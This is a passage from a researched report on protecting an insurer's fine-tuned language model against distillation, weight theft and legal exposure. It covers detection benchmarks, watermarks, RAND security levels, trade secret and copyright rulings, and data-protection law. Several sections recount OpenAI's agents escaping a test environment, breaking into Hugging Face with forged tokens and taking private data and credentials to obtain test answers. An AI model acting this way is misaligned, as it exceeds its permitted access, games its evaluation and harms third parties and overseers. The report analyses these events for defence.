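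With groups of 1,500 questions, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of ordinary groups and caught every group that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7 percent of groups in which the attacker sent a tenth of the questions, and 59 percent of those in which the attacker sent a twentieth.

The October benchmark was much less encouraging, even though two of the detector's designers worked on it. It used groups of 50 questions. MMD flagged all 20 groups from QEDKS, whose follow-up questions form an unusual pattern, but none of the 20 from SeqKD. SEAT, an older detector, had almost the same results. PRADA, also older, flagged none of the QEDKS groups and one of the 20 SeqKD groups. It also flagged one of the four ordinary groups, but four groups are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

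Group size probably explains some of the difference, since a small shift is harder to see in 50 questions than in 1,500. The source of the questions matters too, since four-fifths of the SeqKD questions were real people's prompts to chatbots, whereas the earlier study included attackers who sent Wikipedia passages to a model that normally received film reviews. Larger groups also take longer to fill, so a copier who needs only 1,000 answers from one account would finish before a 1,500-question group was complete.

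The insurer would find it hard to tell realistic fake claims from real ones by their content, but it could notice an unusual number of them. If an adjuster normally drafts ten reports a day, a daily limit of 20 would mean that collecting 10,000 answers from one account takes 500 working days. Companies with public services can't rely on such a limit, because a copier can open more accounts.

### Answers altered to spoil the copy

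An owner can also change the answers to make them less useful for training. The benchmark tested three ways of doing this. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) favours tokens that should mislead a model trained on them. DOGe retrains the original's last layer for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each answer before the customer sees it. For this test, Liu and colleagues copied Qwen2.5-72B into the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the change in the copy's accuracy, in percentage points.

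| Attack | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine combinations made a noticeable difference. The study gives no margins of error, so the changes of less than a point may be due to chance. The defences also have little to disrupt if the copier learns little from the answers, and the starting model's score, which would help show how much it learned, is missing here too. These defences might work better against a copier who was learning a new skill.

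The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. They also warn that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such measures. For an insurer, the greater danger is a false alarm, because a subtle change to an honest adjuster's report could put a wrong figure into a settlement.

### Decoys, linked accounts and hidden reasoning

Dai and Dong's defence, Knowledge Trap, is meant to make a copier waste questions. When a session looks suspicious, the software adds a sentence to its answer about an obscure but genuine topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. A program that bases its next question on the last answer may then keep asking about topics in a network of 1,500, none of which helps with the real task. Across the three subjects, this reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2 percent on average, without lowering accuracy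 for legitimate users.

The trap works best on copiers who choose their questions based on earlier answers, so it would do little against an adjuster with a prepared list of claims. Its suspicion score also rises with the length of a session and counts any question of eight or more tokens as long. With the published settings, a long enough session of ordinary prompts would cross the threshold. The accuracy tests would not necessarily measure how much irrelevant remarks, such as one about medieval medicine in a claims report, annoy users.

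*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense against copiers who use many accounts. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. The method gives different accounts the same seed when they ask similar questions at the same point in their use of a topic. Each account still receives normal, varied answers, but they repeat the answers other accounts receive.

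In the simplest version, which ignores the questions' content, 50 accounts with 200 answers each would yield 200 different answers instead of 10,000. In theory, the gap between the copy's training error and its error on new data would then be about seven times as large, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√200 instead of 1/√10,000. Student models trained under the full method did worse at mathematics and coding. The method's main attraction for customers is that someone with a single account loses nothing, but this is also its main weakness against an insider.

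Anthropic concentrated on hiding Claude's reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specified that the figure referred to reasoning tokens. The false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but a customer may have to pay for a legitimate request that the system blocks.

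That is the best result reported against real copiers, although it comes from the company's own measurements and doesn't show how much worse the copied models became. The insurer could not easily do the same, because its adjusters need to read the model's reasons for finding a driver at fault, so the valuable reasoning is part of the answer.

### Watermarks that should survive in the copy

An owner that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that only the owner can detect. In one scheme from the benchmark, a secret key and the previous few tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favors tokens from that quarter. A copy trained on enough of this text should learn the same preference. A test called Radioactivity checks for this pattern and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at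 least this strong if the copy had not been trained on watermarked text.

| Attack | Copy trained on plain answers | Copy trained on watermarked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

A working test would give high values in the middle column and very low ones on the right. With SeqKD, the watermark left no clear trace. With SODA, the evidence of a watermark was stronger in the copy trained without it than in the copy trained with it. With QEDKS, both copies gave a result that should occur by chance about once in 40 million trials. Since one of them had trained only on answers without the watermark, the test must have reacted to something else.

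The other two schemes, ADFP and GINSEW, did no better. ADFP detected no signal in the SeqKD and SODA copies and almost none in QEDKS. GINSEW's readings were tiny for every copy, with or without a watermark. All the copies were trained on 1,000 answers, and a watermark might survive better in a copy trained on millions.

A copier can also try to remove a watermark by rewriting the answers before training. Liu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, paraphrasing the answers with a program and translating them into French and back. There was hardly any watermark to remove, but translation lowered the copies' accuracy by 5 to 11 points and paraphrasing lowered it by less than 4. Both methods also made the answers much less like the original model's.

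### Testing whether one model descends from another

DuFFin tests for copying without changing a model's answers. It gives the original model and the suspected copy the same multiple-choice questions and counts how often their answers match. The benchmark used 508 questions to test three copies of Qwen2.5-72B and four models that were not copies.

| Model | Copied from the original? | Agreement |
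|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| QEDKS copy | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model | No | 27.8% |
| SODA copy | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD copy | Yes | 25.2% |

A copy scored higher than a non-copy in only two of the 12 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.167, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The two highest-scoring models came from Alibaba, which also made the original and presumably trained them in similar ways. Models can therefore agree because they share a background or because both answer correctly. If a rival used the same open-weight base model as the insurer and fine-tuned it on the rival's own claims, the two models might agree often without any copying.

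### False accusations and convincing evidence

An honest owner who trusts a bad test can make a false claim of ownership. Even a fairly good test is risky if the owner uses it on many models. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, testing 500 models that weren't copied would produce about five false accusations.

A dishonest owner could examine a competitor's model, pick questions that both companies' models answer the same way, and present them as a secret fingerprint. Somebody could also train a model to imitate another company's watermark, so that the model's text appears to come from that company. Liu and colleagues cite research on false ownership claims and imitated watermarks.

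To show convincingly that a model is a copy, an owner should finalize its test before seeing the suspect model, for instance by depositing the questions and scoring rule with a third party. It should also run the test on models that are certainly not copies, including several fine-tuned from the suspect's base model, and publish how many the test wrongly identifies as copies.

A planted question with a meaningless reply, like the one Zhang and colleagues used to recognise products built on their model, can identify stolen or fine-tuned weights. It is less useful against someone who copies a model through its answers, because they won't collect the reply unless they ask that question.

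The insurer's logs could support a stronger test. Suppose they show that a former adjuster's account requested 1,000 unusual reports. For each request, the insurer could randomly generate 199 more reports from its model with the same settings and never release them. Unless the rival's model trained on the report that was sent, it should assign that report no higher a probability than the others. Ranking the sent report among the 199 unsent ones by probability gives a p-value, as it does for a suspected training record. Doing this for all 1,000 requests would reveal even a small, consistent tendency to assign higher probabilities to the sent reports.

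The unsent answers share the original's style, knowledge and base model, so none of these could explain the preference. The benchmark didn't include such a test. The rival could weaken the test by rewriting the answers before training on them. The test also requires token probabilities from the rival's model, which the insurer might get only through a court.

Account records such as payment details, network addresses and timing can show who collected a model's answers, as in Anthropic's case against MiniMax, but not what the collector did with them. The most persuasive case would combine those records with a test on the suspect model that reliably avoids flagging models that weren't trained on the answers.

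## Theft of the model files

An engineer who copies the insurer's adapter file gets the original in seconds, whereas an adjuster would need thousands of queries to build an imitation from the model's answers. The insurer's logs will not show what the engineer does with the file afterwards.

### What a thief gains

A thief who runs the model privately can query it as often as the hardware allows. An attacker who needs 3,000 queries to extract a claimant's diagnosis would take 150 days through the insurer's drafting tool at 20 queries a day, but only an hour or two on a rented graphics processor.

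The thief also avoids most of the model's protections. Output filters and permission checks are separate programs that the thief doesn't run, and further fine-tuning can often remove refusals that the insurer trained into the weights. The thief can see every token's probability and compare the model with its public base, which makes membership inference and extraction more effective. Differential privacy is the main protection that still works after the theft.

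The thief pays nothing for training or a licence. The American research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two other things a thief needs to use stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture. Anyone can look up the architecture of the insurer's base model, and common LoRA software saves the base model's name in a configuration file next to the adapter.

### A file that takes seven seconds to copy

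The time in seconds to copy a file is its size in bytes times eight, divided by the connection speed in bits per second. These are the times at 100 megabits per second.

| File | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's 5,000 reports | 10 megabytes | Under 1 second |
| The insurer's adapter | 84 megabytes | 7 seconds |
| Its 8-billion-parameter base model | 16 gigabytes | 21 minutes |
| A frontier model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours |

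The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, can fill terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make theft easier to notice or prevent. The insurer's model lacks that protection, because a thief can download the base model from its maker and needs to steal only the adapter. Sending the adapter over the network looks much like an employee sharing a short video.

Many teams merge the adapter into the base model to simplify serving, but this adds little protection when the base model is public. Each merged matrix is W + BA, where W is the public base matrix. A thief with access to the server can subtract W there, factor the difference back into two thin matrices, and send out about 84 megabytes with small rounding errors. A private base model protects the adapter better. If a company has continued training its base model on its own text, as Thomson Reuters did, an adapter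 trained on that model would be of little use without the much larger base model file.

RAND focused on weights partly because frontier developers often take their training data from public sources or buy it. But the insurer's data is confidential, and a thief who finds the prepared dataset gets all 5,000 reports without having to extract them from the adapter.

### Where the copies are

| Place | What it holds | Why it is a risk |
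|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Dataset, checkpoints, finished adapter | Finished jobs leave files on shared disks |
| Registry, the catalogue from which engineers deploy models | Every released version | One login may open all of them |
| Serving machines | The adapter, readable in memory | They accept requests from many users |
| Backups | Old versions of all of these | They survive when someone deletes the original |
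| Developers' laptops | Copies for testing | They leave the building and run unrelated software |
| Edge devices, such as a claims assessor's tablet | A compressed copy of the whole model | Whoever steals the device can attack it at leisure |

Training quickly produces many copies of the model. Three passes through the insurer's reports in batches of eight take 1,875 steps, so a program that saves a checkpoint every 200 steps leaves nine copies. Five trial runs with different settings leave 45.

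Even a leading laboratory can lose track of its model files. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company locked down the weights of the research models involved by 23 July. It then found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

### How the files get out

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. The attacks that matter most to an ordinary company are fairly mundane.

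A thief with a stolen password or access token can download the adapter from the registry just as an engineer would. Such credentials are often publicly accessible. For example, OpenAI's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a single public dataset.

Insiders can leak a model without breaking in. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online soon after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral AI's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases people got complete, working weights, and the developers could not recall them. The Mistral leak is more relevant to companies that have a vendor build their model, since staff at either company can leak it.

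An exposed server may not require a password. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open an endpoint where anyone on the internet could run code. OpenAI's agents used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Compromised software packages can give attackers similar access from inside, as malicious versions of LiteLLM did before the Mercor breach.

Attackers can also use model downloads, because some older file formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the model. A repository can also include ordinary malware. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads before its removal. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), it installed a program that stole browser sessions, VPN settings and the SSH keys that engineers use to log in to servers. The download count doesn't measure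 the number of victims, and there seem to be no reports that the attackers went on to steal weights. But an engineer who tried the package on a work laptop could have given the attackers access to the company's registry.

There also seems to be no well-documented public case of anyone stealing a company's fine-tuned adapter. As with extraction, this is weak reassurance, because a company might never notice that someone had spent seven seconds copying the file.

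### What the agents took from Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores public and private models and datasets for many organisations, so a single break-in there could expose many enterprise models. The agents that attacked it were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) left open whether the agents had reached customers' data.

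According to the company's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested that they held challenges and solutions for the test. The agents also read some operational records of searches.

The agents therefore reached private datasets, but neither company has reported that they took a customer's private model. According to OpenAI, which gave more detail, they copied rows from private datasets, a private 16-megabyte archive and a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. They also took four of Hugging Face's own private code repositories and credentials for its VPN, cloud accounts and messaging system. The 731-megabyte file was nearly nine times the size of the insurer's adapter, so a model like the insurer's would not have been too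 large to copy.

Customers' models may have escaped theft partly because the agents were looking for something else. Their tools could have been used to steal more. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) analysed files that the agents had left in two public repositories and found programs for searching stored copies of hard drives. It also found working credentials that anyone could have taken, including a database login with no expiry date.

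Network restrictions also kept the agents from connecting to the main database of Hugging Face's public platform, which accepted only approved addresses and private links, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*. However, Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the lack of bulk copying in the logs investigators reviewed does not prove that no other data left.

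### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades the protection of model weights by the attackers a system should be able to withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access control, logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
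| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, an elite outside team to test the defences |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

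RAND based these levels on interviews with 32 experts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

Observers still place the leading AI companies around the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) rates them at roughly SL3. It also reports that in April unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, a serious lapse, though not a theft of the weights. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, guessed that most leading laboratories were moving from SL2 to SL3. Neither estimate is an audit, and no official body seems to have published a comparable rating.

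The companies' stated aims are higher. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry. But Anthropic also acknowledges that, without help, it would probably be difficult or impossible for it to make its models highly robust against misuse by state-level actors.

When RAND's experts judged how feasible each attack was, they assumed that an average technology company had only SL1 protection. SL2 is a realistic goal for the insurer, because much of it consists of buying standard products and configuring them properly. But it doesn't cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. A departing engineer is probably also the person most likely to want this adapter.

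Full SL3 requires an insider-threat programme, continual testing by people who try to break in, and staff with experience of advanced hacking groups. These measures are hard to justify for a model that cost a few hundred dollars to train, although the medical details in the reports may deserve more protection than the model itself. RAND advises organisations to complete one level before investing in the next. Once the insurer has the basics in place, it could still adopt two of the cheaper SL3 measures by letting staff use the model only through software that never returns the file, and by requiring two people to approve any download. SL4 mainly suits organisations that expect attacks by foreign intelligence agencies, such as defence laboratories.

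### What each protection can do

Encrypting stored files, known as encryption at rest, protects them if a laptop or backup disk is stolen, unless the thief also gets the key. It does little against stolen credentials, because a storage service normally decrypts a file for anyone whose token it accepts. The agents downloaded the 731-megabyte file with a token they had forged using Hugging Face's own signing material. The serving machine also has to decrypt the adapter to use it, unless confidential computing keeps it encrypted in memory.

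Keeping the keys in a separate system also lets the insurer destroy a key and so make every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect a copy that a thief has already decrypted. An edge device that works offline has to store the key alongside the adapter, so the insurer should avoid putting the adapter there unless assessors need it.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Such a limit does almost nothing to protect a small adapter. To make stealing a one-terabyte model take a year, a company would have to cap outgoing data at about 32 kilobytes per second. At that rate, someone could copy the insurer's adapter in 44 minutes.

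Restricting where a machine can send data is more promising. The serving machine needs to answer adjusters on the internal network, but it usually has no reason to contact the internet. But any exception can give an attacker a way to send data out. OpenAI's test environment blocked direct connections, so the agents exploited flaws in the one service that fetched software packages for them. They then moved stolen data out of Hugging Face through its own public datasets, and an allow-list that included Hugging Face would have permitted this.

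With fewer copies of the model files, the insurer has fewer machines to restrict and fewer keys to manage. It could delete checkpoints once it has chosen the final adapter and keep the adapter off laptops, and few employees would notice.

Investigators can use access logs to find out what a thief took, though the logs can't stop a copy that takes seven seconds. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs that it recovered from their base on Modal, then matched them with its own platform's logs. A victim can't count on recovering an attacker's logs, so its own logs are even more important. Staff also have to act on warnings. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious scanning on 27 June, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

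The Weight Custody Manifest, a newer standard proposed by the security company OPAQUE, would tie weights to approved hardware so that a stolen file would not run elsewhere (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so the insurer shouldn't rely on it yet.

### A large cloud or the company's own machines

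The argument for using a large cloud provider is that it already has guarded buildings, key-management systems and security staff on duty at night. RAND found that organisations gain various protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers. At the lowest security level, it advises them to rely on existing security products because homemade ones are more likely to introduce new weaknesses.

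However, a cloud is a shared target, and its operators can access the machines. It also can't protect customers from all their own mistakes. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised in July, but that did little to protect the customer with the open endpoint.

Hosting in-house keeps the provider's staff away from the files. This suits the insurer's model unusually well because the model fits on a single graphics processor and the machine could run without an internet connection. But the insurer would then have to do the patching, monitoring and guarding itself. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes guidance for organisations to check a model's origin before testing it and to add their own safety controls. According to *The Governance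 Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026), many companies adopt open-weight models for privacy and control without addressing the risks.

For an insurer with a small security team, a large cloud is probably safer, provided the insurer controls the account and the keys and gives the storage no public address. In-house hosting is better for an organisation that already runs a well-staffed data centre, or that fears the cloud operator more than it fears ordinary thieves. With either host, an engineer who has permission to download the adapter can still steal it.

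## Ownership, deletion and the legal status of the model

Once an engineer has taken the adapter, or the contract with a training provider has ended, the insurer has to rely on its legal rights. Some of these depend on its contracts, and others on questions that courts have only begun to answer, such as whether a model is a copy of the text it was trained on.

### Who owns the fine-tuned weights

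Under OpenAI's services agreement, customers own what they send in and get the rights to the answers, but fine-tuned weights are neither input nor answer. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, records OpenAI's promise that a fine-tuned model stays exclusive to the customer, so OpenAI doesn't share it with others or use it to train other models. But the January 2026 terms it quotes give customers only a limited right to use the services, and no ownership. The insurer would therefore have exclusive use of a model it could not take elsewhere. When OpenAI retired the base model, the insurer would be left with its training data and any answers it had saved.

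The insurer could try to rebuild the model by training an open-weight one on those answers. But OpenAI's business terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, and it is debatable whether an internal drafting tool competes with OpenAI. The insurer would do better to keep its cleaned dataset, which it could use to train a replacement without OpenAI's output.

An insurer that adapts Llama 3.1 in-house is in a much stronger position, because it owns the modifications it makes under Meta's licence, and Meta can't switch off a file the insurer has already downloaded. The licence still requires any model the insurer distributes to have a name beginning with "Llama", and it ends if the insurer sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the insurer's intellectual property.

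| Arrangement | Can the insurer take the file away? | What happens when the maker retires the base model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fine-tuning service | No | The fine-tuned model stops working |
| In-house training on Llama | It already has the file | Nothing |
| Built by a vendor | Only if the contract allows it | Depends on whether the insurer also holds the base weights |

A contract should name the files the vendor must hand over, including checkpoints, and set a deadline, because slogans such as Together AI's "custom models you own" don't specify these details. It should also cover the base model, because an adapter for a vendor's private model is of very little use without a licence to run that model.

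Copyright may not protect the weights themselves, because a training program computes them and American copyright requires a human author. Owners therefore rely mainly on contracts and trade secret law.

### Keeping a trade secret while somebody else trains on it

Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* sets out the US federal test for a trade secret. Information qualifies if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The insurer's rule for settling whiplash claims and the adapter could both qualify. Which measures are reasonable depends on the circumstances, but an insurer that left its adapter on a server without a password would struggle to convince a court that it had taken them.

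A company can send the reports to a training provider without losing trade secret protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The contract therefore needs a confidentiality clause that covers the dataset, the checkpoints and the weights, and that continues after the contract ends. A promise not to train other models on the data isn't a substitute, because the provider could keep that promise and still show the reports to someone else.

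The law is less clear on whether someone may learn a secret from a model's answers. The federal statute treats theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means of acquiring a secret, but it expressly permits reverse engineering. An adjuster who queried the insurer's model for a rival would be breaching a duty, so that case is fairly easy. A paying customer who did the same could argue that studying the answers is reverse engineering. The insurer could forbid this in its terms and sue for breach of contract, but the breach would not necessarily make the copying a theft of trade secrets.

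The trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler told The New York Times in June 2026 that the legality of distillation, or copying a language model through its answers, is unclear, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. No court seems to have decided whether distillation is misappropriation, and Anthropic's claims against Chinese laboratories are allegations.

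The closest precedent for copying a model by querying it may be *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public request individual life insurance quotes from its database, and a competitor hired somebody to collect more than 43 million of them automatically. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to misappropriating the database, even though anyone could request a single quote. That reasoning would help an owner whose model somebody had queried millions of times. But a database of quotes is easier to reconstruct than a model, and a court might rule differently if somebody had collected only 1,000 answers.

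#### xAI's failed case against OpenAI

Recent rulings show how hard it can be to hold a company liable for trade secrets its new hires took from a former employer. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because allegations about OpenAI's own conduct were, in the words of her order, "notably absent" (MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026)). Lin thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees. In June she dismissed an amended version without allowing xAI to try again, holding that asking new staff about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). An insurer whose engineer left with the adapter would probably have a good case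 against the engineer, but to win against the new employer it would need evidence of what that company did.

If xAI's case had gone further, the company would have had to show that a particular stolen file shaped a model. Beck Reed Riden's *The black box problem in AI trade secret litigation* contrasts this with the theft of a customer list, which a rival reveals by calling the customers on it. Nothing so visible happens when a rival adds 5,000 stolen reports to its training data. The statistical tests for copying would help, but most need access to the rival's model, which usually requires a court to allow the case to proceed.

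An owner who wins in court may still receive no money. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a case in which the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld an injunction but no damages, because the plaintiff had not separated the value of its secrets from the rest of the defendant's revenue. An insurer whose settlement rule was stolen would have to estimate how much of a rival's profit came from the rule rather than from the rival's ordinary business. The insurer should therefore record what the rule and the model are worth before any theft occurs.

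### Whether a model is a copy of its training data

In two copyright cases decided a week apart in November 2025, European courts gave apparently opposite answers on whether a model is a copy of its training data. The question also matters to enterprises such as the insurer, whose archive includes doctors' reports and repair estimates that other people wrote. If the adapter is a copy of those documents, the insurer may need permission to store it or send it to somebody. The same theory would help the insurer against a thief, because the adapter would also be a copy of the reports its own staff wrote.

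On 4 November, the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that distributing the model in Britain meant dealing in an "infringing copy". The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible file can be an "article" under the relevant law, but held that an infringing copy must be a copy. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, the court found that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

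The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion on 11 November. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court ruled that lyrics memorised in a language model are reproductions, both in the model and in its answers. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis, covered preparing the training data but not training the model. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

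The two courts disagree less than it appears, because they had different evidence. GEMA showed that simple prompts produced the lyrics. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* notes that the London court saw no comparable evidence. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, points out that Getty did not try to prove that the weights contained its pictures. Getty argued that it didn't need to, because making the model would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain. The High Court therefore did not have to decide the legal consequences of a model having memorised a work.

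#### The songs in Suno's model

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six songs. Conventus Law gives a detailed account. Suno said its weights could not hold even 1 percent of the training data. The court replied that GEMA was claiming only six songs, and that models tend to retain what they see often. (An insurer would struggle to make Suno's argument at all, since its adapter probably has room for the whole archive several times over.)

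The copy also did not have to be exact. The court compared the model with an MP3 file, which discards detail but is still a copy of the song. GEMA had entered some prompts up to 176 times before getting a match, but the court didn't regard repetition as steering the model. It added that the data-mining exception does not apply at all if a developer can't prevent memorisation.

American courts may be less willing to find a copy. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts that they will do so only where a work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in such cases, though he and Cooper both consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. One appearance in 176 attempts was enough in Munich, but an American judge might well decide that a record produced that rarely is not straightforward to extract.

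Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich approach treats a side effect of training as copying and undermines the data-mining exception. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, argues that it also favours closed models over open ones. An open model's maker distributes the alleged copy with every download, whereas a closed model can stay on a server in another country.

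That distinction could matter in Britain as well. Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that even if Getty won its appeal, only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion would infringe, because the weights behind the online version never enter the country. On that reasoning, an insurer would take a greater legal risk by sending its adapter to a British subsidiary than by keeping the adapter on a server abroad and letting the subsidiary query it there.

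None of these rulings is final. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and Suno can appeal too. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*), and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

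The EU's highest court is considering *Like Company v Google*, a case about Google's Gemini. Its adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, said on 3 November 2026 that the data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's broadest statement in the Suno case. But Szpunar's advice doesn't bind the judges, and he considered the questions about training hypothetical. He also reserved the right to refine his views on such points in later cases (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

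A provider's indemnity may not cover a claim that the model's weights are themselves an unlawful copy of a doctor's report. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect API customers against a different kind of claim, that the output infringes somebody's rights, with an exception for infringement the customer knew or should have known about.

### When the model itself is personal data

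Whether European data protection law applies to a model's weights depends on whether they contain information about identifiable people. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, so merely keeping one isn't subject to the law. The European Data Protection Board rejected that general conclusion in December 2024 in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

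The insurer would find this hard to satisfy, given how many phone numbers attackers recovered in the Enron experiments. Without strong evidence to the contrary from its own tests, an insurer subject to EU law should treat an ordinary adapter trained on identifiable claimants as personal data. The case for anonymity would be much stronger for an adapter trained with a strict differential privacy limit.

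If the adapter is personal data, giving it to a cloud host is legally similar to giving the host the claims archive. The insurer would need a data processing agreement with the host. To send the adapter outside the European Economic Area, the insurer would also need a recognised legal basis for the transfer, such as the EU's standard contractual clauses.

A stolen adapter would be a personal data breach. The insurer would have 72 hours after learning of the theft to notify its regulator, unless harm to the claimants was unlikely. It would also have to tell the claimants if the risk to them was high. Encryption can remove the duty to tell the claimants, provided the thief did not get the key. An insurer that treats the adapter only as software could easily miss the deadline.

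### Taking one record out of a trained model

Suppose Ms Keller asks the insurer to erase her data, and the law entitles her to this. Deleting her report from the file server and the training set stops the insurer from using it again, but doesn't change the adapter already trained on it.

The cleanest remedy is to delete her report and train a new adapter from the original base model. The new adapter can't contain anything learned from the report, provided no other document repeats its contents. Each run costs a few hundred dollars, so the insurer could collect deletion requests and retrain every month. Thomson Reuters could hardly do that, because its training run was far more expensive.

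Splitting the training data into separate shards reduces the retraining needed to delete a record. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, proposes training a model on each shard and combining the models' predictions. To delete a record, the owner retrains only the model trained on it. With small classifiers, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for pictures of house numbers.

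With ten shards of 500 reports, the insurer could remove Ms Keller for about a tenth of the usual cost. The saving shrinks when several people ask at once. Ten requests spread at random would affect, on average,

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 shards

Each adapter would also learn from far fewer reports, and the server would have to run all ten for every draft. Full retraining is the better choice for a model as cheap as the insurer's.

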